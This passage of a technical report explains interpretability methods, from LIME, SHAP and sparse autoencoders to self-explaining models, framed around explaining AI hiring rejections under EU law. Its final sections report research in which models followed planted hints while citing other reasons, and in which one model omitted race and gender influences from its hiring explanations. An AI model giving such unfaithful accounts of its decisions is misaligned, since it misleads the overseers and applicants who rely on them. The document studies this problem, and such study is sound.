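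Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed many of the AI Act's other rules on high-risk systems, but it did not change Article 86 or its start date. For uses such as hiring and credit, the postponed rules now apply from 2 December 2027. They include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, according to FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a guide from a privacy think tank. An employer could therefore argue that no hiring system counts as high-risk until then, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to.

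Under the amended Article 111, the AI Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Read literally, this means that an employer could keep using an unchanged screening system from 2026 and never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unchanged. The GDPR has no such exemption, so an applicant whom software rejects today without human involvement has a stronger claim under the right that CK used.

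## The wolf classifier that looked at snow: explaining with a simpler stand-in model

An employer who doesn't know how a language model reached its "No" can fit a simpler model to its answers and explain the simpler model instead. In the best-known test of this idea, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016, *Why Should I Trust You?*) deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose just 20 training photos, in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other photos, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

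The researchers showed ten of the classifier's answers to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight answers were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without any. Ten students trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned the snow or the background as something it might be using. The students then saw the same photos again, with the parts of each image that had counted most towards the answer. Afterwards, only three trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned the snow.

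This explanation was useful, and the researchers knew it was true because they had built the flaw into the classifier. How much the explanations helped is less certain. All 27 students saw them, so some may have noticed the snow simply because they were looking a second time.

### How LIME works

The explanations came from LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in the same paper. "Model-agnostic" means that the method needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any model. To explain one answer, LIME goes through four steps:

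1. Make thousands of altered copies of the input. For a photo, the software divides the image into patches of similar pixels and greys out a random selection of them. For a text, it deletes random words.
2. Run the model on every copy and record its output, for example the probability of "wolf".
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the recorded outputs, using only a few patches or words. Each of these gets one number, the amount it adds to the output when it is present.

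The last step looks for the linear model *g* that minimises

Σ π(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

where *f*(*z*) is the original model's output for an altered copy *z*, and *z*′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which parts of the input are still there. The weight π(*z*) is exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. The user also sets a limit on how many patches or words *g* may use, so that a person can take in the result.

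To check whether such explanations are faithful, Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to models that were simple enough to read directly and used at most ten words for any text. On average, LIME found more than 90% of the words these models used.

They also showed that people can repair a model with LIME's help. A text classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right 94% of the time on posts from the same collection. LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words like "Posting", which comes from the message header and happened to appear almost only in the atheist posts. On newly collected websites about the two subjects, the classifier was right only 57% of the time. Crowd workers with no training in machine learning then looked at explanations and struck out words that seemed irrelevant. After three rounds, which took just under 11 minutes in total, the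 retrained classifiers did much better on the websites.

### Shapley values

LIME's results depend on choices such as σ, which has no obviously correct value. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP, which takes its weights from game theory instead. It uses Shapley values, which divide a team's earnings among its members. In SHAP, the members are the features of the input, such as the words of a text, and the earnings are the model's output.

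Imagine adding the words to an empty text one at a time, in every possible order. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the output at the moment it is added:

φ = Σ [ |*S*|! · (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *f*(*S* and the word) − *f*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of words, *S* runs through every set of the other words, and |*S*| is the number of words in *S*. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings of the *n* words in which exactly the words in *S* come before the word in question.

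Lundberg and Lee show that, among explanations that give each feature one number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have all three of the following properties. First, the numbers plus the model's output for an empty input equal its actual output. Second, a feature that is absent from the input gets zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every context, its number does not go down. LIME can violate the first or third property with its usual weights, but with one particular choice of weights, its linear fit produces exactly the Shapley values.

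In practice, SHAP has to approximate. Twenty words have over a million subsets, so it tries only a sample of them. Most models also cannot run with part of their input missing, so SHAP fills the gaps with values from other examples and averages the results.

### An explanation of "not bad"

A small example shows what these numbers can hide. Suppose a model scores how positive a review is, from 0 to 1, and we look at the words "not" and "bad". The second column gives the model's scores. The other columns give the scores we get from a linear fit that weights all four inputs equally, and from adding up the Shapley values.

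| Words in the review | Model | Linear fit | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| "bad" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| "not" | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| "not bad" | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The linear fit starts at 0.3, adds 0.3 for "not" and adds nothing for "bad". It is off by 0.2 on every input and explains 36% of the variance in the scores. The Shapley values are also 0.3 for "not" and 0 for "bad". Adding "not" to the empty review lowers the score by 0.1, and adding it to "bad" raises the score by 0.7, so its average effect is 0.3. Adding "bad" lowers the score by 0.4 on its own and raises it by 0.4 after "not", so its average effect is zero. Deleting "bad" from "not bad" lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.4, but a reader would conclude from either explanation that "bad" doesn't matter.

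The zero is a correct average of two large effects, but someone who wants to know about this particular review needs only one of them.

LIME can do better here because it gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. If the weight halves with each deleted word, "bad" gets about 0.13 and "not" about 0.43. As the weights of more distant copies shrink further, these values approach 0.4 and 0.7, the effects of deleting each word from "not bad". But this surrogate would predict a score of −0.3 for a review with neither word, while the model gives it 0.5. Depending on σ, "bad" can get anything from 0 to 0.4 for the same model and review, so such an explanation means little without the value of σ used.

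Another remedy is to let the surrogate treat words as a group. The formula

score = 0.5 − 0.1 · *not* − 0.4 · *bad* + 0.8 · *not* · *bad*

where each word counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, matches the model on all four inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) favours attributions to groups of features for a similar reason. It proves that one number per feature cannot capture even some very simple functions in which features are correlated, whereas groups can. For longer texts, however, an exact formula of this kind may need a term for every possible combination of words. That is 1,024 terms for ten words, and by then the surrogate is no easier to read than a table of all the model's answers.

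### Rudin's argument against surrogates

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes a general argument from this difficulty. If a surrogate were completely faithful to the original model, it would be equal to the original, and we could use it instead. A simpler surrogate must therefore be wrong for some inputs. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and a person who receives an explanation cannot tell whether theirs is one of the wrong ones.

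She also argues that a surrogate can match the original model's outputs but reach them in a different way. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that this model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But Rudin thinks COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. In that case, "you are predicted to be arrested because you are black" would predict COMPAS's scores fairly well but be a false account of how it computes them. She would rather call such findings "trends" than explanations.

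For important decisions, she recommends models that people can read in the first place. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts new arrests just as well. She argues that complicated models rarely have much advantage when the data consist of meaningful categories like these.

Her first argument is narrower than it sounds, because by "explanation" she means a second model that reproduces most of the first one's behaviour. A counterfactual explanation, like those in the phone contract case, can be completely true of one decision without reproducing anything else. LIME is somewhere in between. Two years before Rudin, Ribeiro and colleagues accepted that an explanation usually cannot be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model. They asked only that it match the model near the input being explained, and suggested estimating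 how well it does so and telling the user. This partly answers the point about the 90%. In the "not bad" example, a user who learned that the linear fit explains 36% of the variance would know not to rely on it.

A surrogate with a small reported error can still use different features from the model it imitates. LIME is less prone to this problem than ProPublica's method was, because it changes the inputs itself and records how the model's output changes. If a model never receives a person's race, changing the race in the file does not change the output, so LIME gives race a weight of zero. However, LIME feeds the model photos with grey patches and sentences with missing words, and the model may be reacting to this damage.

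Rudin's alternative is also harder to apply to text. She had mostly worked with records like those of courts, hospitals and power grids. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a linear model with five to ten features may suit medicine but not text. An employer who wants software to read whole résumés has no three-rule model to use instead.

### When SHAP is no better than guessing

People often use SHAP values to answer practical questions, such as whether a higher income would improve a bank customer's score, or whether a hospital's model is reacting to a watermark on the X-ray. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP cannot guarantee a better answer to either question than guessing.

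Their theorem applies to every method that is "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output for a set of comparison inputs, called the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the number it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from the baseline to the input.

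A simplified example shows the cause of the problem. Suppose two companies score customers by income alone, and the baseline is two customers, one earning €10,000 and the other €50,000.

- Company A gives these two customers scores of 4 and 12, and gives a woman who earns €30,000 a score of 11.
- Company B gives them 12 and 4, and also gives the woman 11.

The baseline average is 8 at both companies, so income gets a SHAP value of 11 − 8 = +3 at both. But the score rises with income at company A and falls with income at company B, so the woman cannot tell from the +3 whether earning more would help her.

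Bilodeau and colleagues show that this can always happen if the model can take sufficiently varied forms, as neural networks can. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, there is a model that has both. Suppose someone uses SHAP values to judge whether more income helps, and is right at least 70% of the time for every model where it does. Then for some models where it doesn't, she is right at most 30% of the time. She could do equally well by ignoring the SHAP values and saying "it helps" at random in 70% of cases. A developer could therefore also build a model to mislead anyone who relies on its SHAP values.

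The theorem describes the worst case, and the methods might do better on real models. To test this, the researchers trained neural networks on five standard tabular datasets and three image datasets, then compared what the attributions implied with how the networks' outputs changed when a feature changed by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all of these tests. LIME, which the theorem does not cover, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, as did two methods based on the model's gradient, which measures its sensitivity to very small changes. On images, every method was close to guessing.

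This last result is compatible with the wolf experiment. The students had to notice that the highlighted regions kept showing snow, whereas the image tests concerned the effect of single pixels. An explanation can reveal a crude flaw common to many answers and still be useless for predicting what a small change to one input would do.

Bilodeau and colleagues describe several ways around this problem. All the methods they tested recover a linear model's behaviour exactly, and the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes to the input. For larger changes, the user can run the model many times on altered inputs and observe the outputs. They prove that this works if there is a limit on how fast the output can change, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. In their example, the user wants to know whether changing ten pixels by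 up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. Detecting this with a probability of over 90% takes about 20,000 runs. By the same formula, five runs would be enough for a single pixel.

When someone has a precise question, such as whether a woman's first name would have changed the answer, it is better to test that directly than to infer it from SHAP values. LIME and SHAP are more useful to people who do not yet know what to ask. They can produce a list of suspicious words, each of which then needs its own test.

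### A language model with built-in concepts

Several years after Rudin's paper, the company Guide Labs applied the paper's central idea to language models. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model that has to express its output in terms of named concepts.

Before the final table turns the last row of activations into token scores, Steerling-8B rewrites the row as a sum of three parts. One is a mixture of patterns for known concepts, each with a name and a description. Another is a mixture of patterns for unknown concepts, which the model found for itself during training and which have no names. The third is whatever remains. Because the final table only multiplies and adds, the score of every token also splits exactly into three parts:

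score = *k* · *w* + *u* · *w* + ε · *w*

where *k*, *u* and ε are the known part, the unknown part and the remainder, and *w* is the list of numbers for that token in the final table. The known part is itself a sum over concepts. For the rejected applicant, the employer could therefore report how many points a concept like "team leadership" had added to the score for "No".

To get the names, the developers had a language model tag 44 million short passages, grouped the tags into about 33,700 concepts, and trained a smaller model to label the rest of the training text. Steerling-8B then learned to predict these labels along with the text.

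Madsen and colleagues define a faithful explanation by two conditions. The first, agreement, requires the explanation's numbers to predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when somebody intervenes on the model. The second, validity, requires the intervention to be of a kind that the model encountered in training. The explanation of "not bad" fails on agreement because it gives "bad" a value of zero, although deleting the word changes the score by 0.4. LIME's grey patches fail on validity if the model has never seen any in training. Steerling-8B learns by filling in masked tokens, so its training includes inputs in which a mask stands for a missing word.

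For the concepts, agreement is exact at the last step, because removing a concept's contribution from the final sum changes the score by exactly that amount. The case is weaker for the input words, whose importance Steerling-8B computes with Integrated Gradients, using the mask as the baseline. The mask baseline makes the comparison more meaningful, but the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues holds for almost any baseline. If the review score varied smoothly between the four inputs according to the exact formula above, Integrated Gradients would also give 0.3 for "not" and 0 for "bad".

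The loss in performance seems moderate, though all the figures come from the developer. Steerling-8B's average benchmark results are within about 10% of those of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. That difference in computation may account for some or all of the gap, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of interpretability. The team also trained smaller models with and without the concept module over a thousandfold range of computation, which gives a better indication. The module slightly reduced performance, and the reduction did not grow with scale. Expecting the same of models far larger than eight billion parameters would be an extrapolation.

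Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim the whole model is understandable. The layers that decide which concepts are active remain as opaque as in any other model. If "team leadership" counted against the applicant, he would still not know why the model detected too little of it in his résumé.

The names may also be incomplete. The paper's example is a concept labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. An explanation that cites this concept would correctly predict the effect of removing it, yet still conceal discrimination. Training includes measures to reduce such leakage, but cannot rule it out. The developers checked the names by showing human readers lists of words typical of the passages with a given label. Readers found a clearly recognisable concept in 55% of their responses and none in 17%. In a blind comparison on 34 concepts, they rated the machine-written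 names at 3.98 out of 5 on average and names written by other people at 3.50. This is good evidence that the names fit the labelled passages, but it doesn't test whether the patterns inside Steerling-8B carry only the information their names suggest.

An employer could apply LIME to an ordinary model he already has with a few queries, but he could not add these concepts that way, because this approach requires changing how the model is trained. Even in Steerling-8B, unknown concepts far outnumber known ones. The developers' measure of how much of a prediction runs through concepts counts both kinds, so a high value would not mean that a person can read most of the explanation. Someone would still have to work out what the unknown concepts stand for.

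## GPT-4 describing the neurons of GPT-2

It would take people far too long to work out by hand what every part of a large model stands for. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4, the company's most capable model at the time, describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights. Their paper, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reported the first large trial of an explainer model, an AI model that explains another in ordinary language.

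A neuron produces one number per token, its activation. GPT-4 had to describe what kind of text makes that number high. This question is much narrower than why a model rejected a job applicant, but the answer is easier to check, because anyone can run GPT-2 and record when a neuron is active.

### How the scoring works

Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, walk through the procedure, which has three steps:

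1. The researchers ran GPT-2 on 50,000 texts and picked out those on which the neuron was most active. GPT-4 received examples of these, with the neuron's activation beside each token, and wrote a short description such as "days of the week".
2. GPT-4 then received only the description and some texts without activations. It predicted the neuron's activation on every token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
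3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

Suppose the description is "days of the week" and the text has five tokens. The real activations here are invented:

| | Open | Wednesday | , | closed | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted (*p*) | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Real (*a*) | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formula for the correlation is

score = Σ (*p* − mean of *p*)(*a* − mean of *a*) / √( Σ (*p* − mean of *p*)² · Σ (*a* − mean of *a*)² )

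The means are 4 and 2. The products in the numerator are 8, 48, 8, 8 and −12, which add up to 60. The two sums under the root are 120 and 80, so the score is 60 / √9,600, or about 0.61. If the text had ended with "early" instead of "Thursday", and GPT-4 had correctly predicted 0 for it, the score would have been 1. Predictions unrelated to the real activations score about 0. Halving all the predictions would not change the score, because the correlation does not depend on their overall scale.

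Bills and colleagues also tested descriptions more directly, by replacing the neuron's real activations with the predicted ones while GPT-2 was running and measuring how much its output probabilities changed. A description scores 1 if the probabilities stay the same, and 0 if they change as much as they would if the neuron always produced its average activation. This test took too much computation to run on every neuron, so they mostly relied on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

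### Mostly low scores

GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons. OpenAI's shorter announcement, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. The average was about 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024). *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) illustrates the successes with a neuron in the fifth layer that is active on citations. But OpenAI found most of the well-explained neurons "not very interesting", and there were many interesting ones that GPT-4 did not explain well.

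GPT-4's limitations only partly explain the low scores. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4, but *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* notes that these scored low too. Some neurons may have no short description, either because they mix several concepts or because they represent something people have no word for. GPT-4 was also worse than people at predicting activations from a description, so a good description could get a low score because of bad predictions. The method did worse on later layers, and Atkinson and Feucht report that scores fell steeply as the target model got larger, which is discouraging for explaining models much larger than GPT-2.

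### What the best descriptions got wrong

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) counted about 1,700 descriptions that scored 0.8 or more and tested a random sample of 300 of them in two ways.

The first test was observational. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each one in a sentence. The researchers also searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 decide whether these fit the description. On average, the neurons were active on only 64% of the strings that fit their descriptions, and only 50% of the strings that activated a neuron fit its description. The "days of the week" neuron was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". A neuron for four-digit years was active on "1959" but not on "2003", and one for reflexive pronouns was active on "themselves"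 but not on "herself".

Bills and colleagues had claimed only that such descriptions account for most of a neuron's strongest activity. Huang and colleagues used a stricter test that counted any activation above zero, so a neuron that is very active on years and barely active on a few unrelated words would do badly. That may explain some of the 50%, but it doesn't explain why the neuron failed to activate on Thursdays.

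A description this inaccurate can still score 0.8 because the score came from just ten texts, the five on which the neuron was most active and five random ones. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000", with the description "years 2000 and 2001". The five top texts all contain "2000", so the description does well on them. The mistake shows only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If one text in 1,000 does, the probability of this is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases the description can get a perfect score, although it is wrong about one of the two years it names. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) finds that most evaluations of neuron descriptions in image models miss the same kind of error, because they only compare a description with the inputs that activate the neuron most.

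The second test changed neurons' activations and checked the effect on GPT-2's answers. GPT-2 might continue "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If a neuron carries the information about the year, giving it the activation it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". Huang and colleagues ran such tests on tasks like converting miles to kilometres and naming a country's capital. They ranked the neurons in a layer by how well a description such as "numbers" or "locations" had scored for them, swapped the activations of a growing share of them, and counted how often the answer changed as expected.

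On most tasks, the neurons that GPT-4's descriptions pointed to had about as much effect as neurons picked at random. Those described as numerical had somewhat more effect. The effect was much larger when the researchers picked neurons whose activations were high on the relevant words and low on others. So the layers did contain neurons that mattered for these tasks, but the descriptions were a poor guide to which ones, and would be of little use to an engineer deciding what to repair. Huang and colleagues also found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer, so even a perfect description of one neuron would have explained little about GPT-2's behaviour.

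Some of the descriptions are also too vague to be right or wrong. Over 30% contain the phrase "related to". The description "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" doesn't make clear whether question marks are included.

### Sparse autoencoders

Bills and colleagues had already found a hint that individual neurons were the wrong thing to describe. In one layer, they searched for weighted mixtures of neurons that GPT-4 could describe well. The descriptions of these mixtures scored 0.72 on average, compared with 0.15 for the layer's individual neurons. The search selected mixtures for high scores, so the scores are not evidence that GPT-2 uses those mixtures. But they do show that GPT-4 can write high-scoring descriptions when its target can be described well.

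Most researchers now look for such mixtures with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few patterns from a very long list. It is a response to superposition, the spreading of each concept over several neurons. As Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, set it out, the SAE takes a row of activations *h* and computes two things:

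*fᵢ* = max(0, *wᵢ* · (*h* − *b*) + *cᵢ*)

*ĥ* = *b* + Σ *fᵢ dᵢ*

For each feature *i*, the number *fᵢ* is how active the feature is on this token, and *dᵢ* is its pattern, a row as long as *h*. Training adjusts *w*, *b*, *c* and *d* so that the rebuilt row *ĥ* is close to *h* while few of the *fᵢ* are above zero. In the earlier example of a layer that fits warehouses, violins and Portugal into two neurons, a text about warehouses and violins produced the activations (0.5, 0.87). Ideally, an SAE with three features would rewrite this as 1 × (1, 0) for warehouses plus 1 × (−0.5, 0.87) for violins, with Portugal at zero. Each feature could then have its own label, which was not possible for either neuron. Attribution graphs use a closely related kind of feature.

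The drawback is that there are many more parts to label. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which trained models to label their own features, used SAEs with about 131,000 features for each layer of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, or some four million in all, too many for people to label. The research group EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost between $1,300 and $8,500, depending on the explainer model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

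Much of the saving comes from an easier test that no longer requires predicting a number for every token. In the version that *C²R* (2026) uses, one language model reads 15 samples and writes a label for the feature, and a second model predicts from the label whether the feature will be active on 15 new samples.

### Where the scores stand in 2026

Labels have become much better at describing what activates a feature. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that writes a label, tests it, and revises it for up to ten rounds. To score a label, a language model writes texts that should activate the feature if the label is right, and closely related texts that should not. On 100 features of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the agent's labels scored 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for an earlier agent's labels. This test is more thorough than the one from 2023 because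 it detects labels that are too broad, when some texts written to fit them don't activate the feature, and labels that are too narrow, when some of the related texts do. But the agent revises its labels to improve these same scores. Its labels also scored only 75.3% on a second model, Qwen3-1.7B, or 80.5% when the agent could draw on lessons from its earlier work.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a label describes what the feature does to the output. They amplified the feature, recorded which tokens became more likely, and scored how well a separate description covered these. The agent got 66.7%, and an earlier method 27.8%. The reason for needing two descriptions is that the trigger and the effect are often different. Of 215 features for which both descriptions passed, only 29.3% had the same meaning at both ends. Some examples:

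| The feature is active on | Amplifying it makes these more likely |
|---|---|
| construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" |
| tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
| trucks | "load", "freight", "sleeper" |
| "progress" and related forms | "whilst", "enquiry" |

The last of these has no apparent logic. A label like "tourism" accurately describes what activates the feature, but it doesn't explain what the feature contributes to the answer. OpenAI warned of this problem in 2023, giving the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which might be used to prepare for a capital letter or to count sentences.

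Zhang and Wang tested how good labels are for the most active features, where good labels matter most. They evaluated more than 600 SAEs by giving a language model a feature's label and three texts, and asking it to rank the texts by how active the feature was. Guessing gets the order right one time in six. The model was right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features that account for the largest share of the activation, and 64.1% of the time for the rest. On average, the most active features had slightly worse labels, though the difference was not significant in two of the seven types of SAE.

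These features also duplicate one another more. In one SAE, one feature was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose", but amplifying either had almost the same effect on the output. An explanation that cites the first feature would make it seem that "the" mattered, when the model may do the same thing for a much wider class of words.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) raises a more basic worry. It reports that labels for SAEs with central parts frozen at random values during training scored about as well as labels for fully trained SAEs. A high score therefore shows that someone can describe when a feature is active, but it is weak evidence that the feature is one of the concepts the model itself works with.

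These numbers also can't all be compared on a single scale. *SAEExplainer* (2026) passes a label if the feature is on average more active on matching texts than on neutral ones, which is a much easier test than getting three texts in the right order. For image models, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that the standard measures of SAE interpretability do not correlate with one another.

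### From labels to an explanation

Suppose the employer in the hiring example had a perfect label for every feature of his model. SAEs typically allow 50 active features per token, the setting Liu and colleagues used for Qwen. With 32 layers, that makes 1,600 active features for the last token of the application alone, and 1.6 million for all 1,000 tokens. Zhang and Wang point out that even if every feature has a clear meaning, nobody can use an explanation with a thousand terms. The employer would have labels instead of numbers, but someone would still have to work out which ones mattered.

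Picking the most active features is not enough to explain an output. A feature for "this is a job application" might be among the most active for every applicant, so it could not explain why a particular one was rejected. Attribution graphs are one way to choose the relevant features, but they have the gaps described earlier, and any mistakes in the labels carry over into the explanation. If each label has a 90% chance of being right and the mistakes are independent, there is only a 35% chance that all the labels are right in an explanation that cites ten features.

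Even a correct label may not explain the answer. If one of the ten is labelled "warehouse work", the employer still has to suppress that feature and run the model again to find out whether it pushed the answer towards "No".

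## Models trained to explain their own decisions, compared with outside explainers

GPT-4 described GPT-2's neurons from the outside, using texts that had activated them. The employer in the hiring example could instead ask the screening model itself why it answered "No". This takes almost no extra work, and the model might have information about its own computation that an outside explainer lacks. But it has also learned from many human justifications for turning people down, so its explanation may be plausible without being faithful to that computation.

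*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li et al., November 2025, later revised) compares models trained to explain themselves with outside explainers. Li and colleagues trained a copy of a target model and other models to explain the target, then scored them all on questions with known answers.

### Three questions with known answers

The first task was to describe what a feature of the target encodes. The explainer received the feature's pattern of numbers directly, in place of a word in its prompt, whereas GPT-4 had worked from example texts. The correct answers were labels from Neuronpedia, a public collection of features that language models have labelled.

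In the second task, the explainer had to predict whether replacing some of the target's activations would change its answer. The target continues "Paris is the capital of" with "France". The researchers replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of" and recorded whether the answer changed, for example to "Italy". The result depends on which token and layers they alter, and they chose the cases so that the answer changed in half of them.

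In the third task, the researchers added a hint with a randomly chosen letter, such as "Hint: A", to a multiple-choice question, and the explainer had to predict whether the hint would change the target's answer. The correct answers for this task and the second one came from running the target, so they are more reliable than the feature labels.

On the first task, with Llama-3.1-8B as the target, the trained copy did clearly better than Qwen3-8B, a model of the same size from another developer. It also beat Llama-3.1-70B, which is almost nine times as large. Its descriptions predicted the features' activity better than the Neuronpedia labels did, which is possible because some of those labels contain mistakes.

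The copy also needed fewer examples. With 1,024 labelled features per layer, less than 1% of the total, it reached 71% and 80% of its final scores on two measures. Qwen reached 35% and 24% of its final scores, which were lower than the copy's.

For the other two tasks, the target was Qwen3-8B. The table gives the share of cases in which the explainer correctly predicted both whether the answer would change and what it would be.

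| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Swapped activations | Planted hint |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1% | 58.1% |

Without training, Qwen correctly answered only 5% of the cases with swapped activations. So it could not simply report on its own computation when asked, and training made more difference than the choice of explainer.

### Privileged access or a shared format

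Li and colleagues attribute the copy's lead to privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about its own internals that other models cannot. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls this a hypothesis and advises caution. It cites supporting experiments in which researchers inserted the pattern for a concept into a model's activations, and the model could sometimes report the concept. But when Song and colleagues asked models to estimate their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, the models did no better than when they estimated the temperature of other models.

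The results on features have a simpler explanation. The copy starts with the same weights as the target, so it represents "warehouse" with about the same pattern of activations. Qwen represents it with a different pattern, so it first has to learn to translate between the two.

Several of Li and colleagues' results support this reading. The two best explainers of Llama-3.1-8B were its copy and Llama-3-8B, an earlier model in the same series. Explainers generally did better the more similar their activations were to the target's. When the researchers gave the large Llama model a converter that already translated the target's activations into the large model's format, its descriptions of features became 14% better and its descriptions of complete activations 2.7 times better. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* reports that an untrained model's descriptions of its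 own activations are sometimes plausible but made up, and that adding a converter with only a few thousand numbers fixes this.

If this is all that privileged access amounts to, an outside explainer with a good enough converter could do just as well.

The copy's 25-point lead on the hint task might come from responding to hints much as the target does. A hint that sways the target will usually sway a close copy too, so the copy's own inclination is a good guess at what the target would do. A shared format cannot explain the lead, because the explainer only has to read the question in this task. Whether predicting the target this way counts as self-knowledge is partly a matter of definition, but it would be useful to the employer either way.

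In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues describe a result that is harder to attribute to imitation. They trained models on explanations of other, similar models' predictions. The trained models' explanations were often more faithful to their own current behaviour than to the behaviour of the models they had been trained to explain. This happened only while the training explanations stayed close enough to the trained model's own behaviour.

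The advantage may not extend beyond such tests, however. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for it in unexpected answers that models give to real users. In one of their cases, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = a random whole number from 0 to max − 1, plus min

In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when it is 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made this mistake in 1 of 30 attempts, so the misleading names were the cause.

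An automated agent ran thousands of such investigations, testing 5 to 15 edits in each at a cost of one to two dollars. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B and an instruction-following version of Llama-3.1-8B to predict which edits would change a behaviour, both in themselves and in each other. Neither model predicted itself better than the other model did after training on the same data, as it should have if it had privileged access. These are nearly the same two models as in Li and colleagues' hint test, which suggests that the advantage depends on the task.

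### What models leave out without special training

Most users get explanations from models that have not been trained to explain their decisions, and these explanations can omit what influenced the answer. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues planted cues in questions, such as a suggested answer, and found that models followed them but gave other reasons. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic found the same problem in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering. Similarly, without training to explain itself, Li and colleagues' Qwen model predicted that the hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, but the hint changed it in roughly half.

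These tests are becoming less informative about the newest models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, point out that stronger models follow planted cues less often, which leaves fewer swayed answers to examine. They quote Anthropic's statement, in its report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

But a model that resists an obvious hint may still fail to mention other influences, as Claude 4 Sonnet did with race and gender in hiring decisions. Karvonen and colleagues also ran their investigations on reasoning models and found many behaviours whose cause a reader could not easily predict from the visible reasoning. In some of these cases, the reasoning was unfaithful.

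### How much an explanation helps to predict the next answer

A test with planted cues shows whether an explanation mentions one particular factor. Mayne and colleagues wanted to know how much a reader learns from the explanation as a whole, so they used a counterfactual test. It has four steps:

1. A model answers a question, for example whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
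2. The researchers pick a similar case, such as a patient who differs only in age and cholesterol.
3. An observer, which is another language model, predicts the first model's answer to the similar case. It does this once knowing only the original question and answer, and once with the explanation as well.
4. The first model answers the similar case, which shows whether the observer was right.

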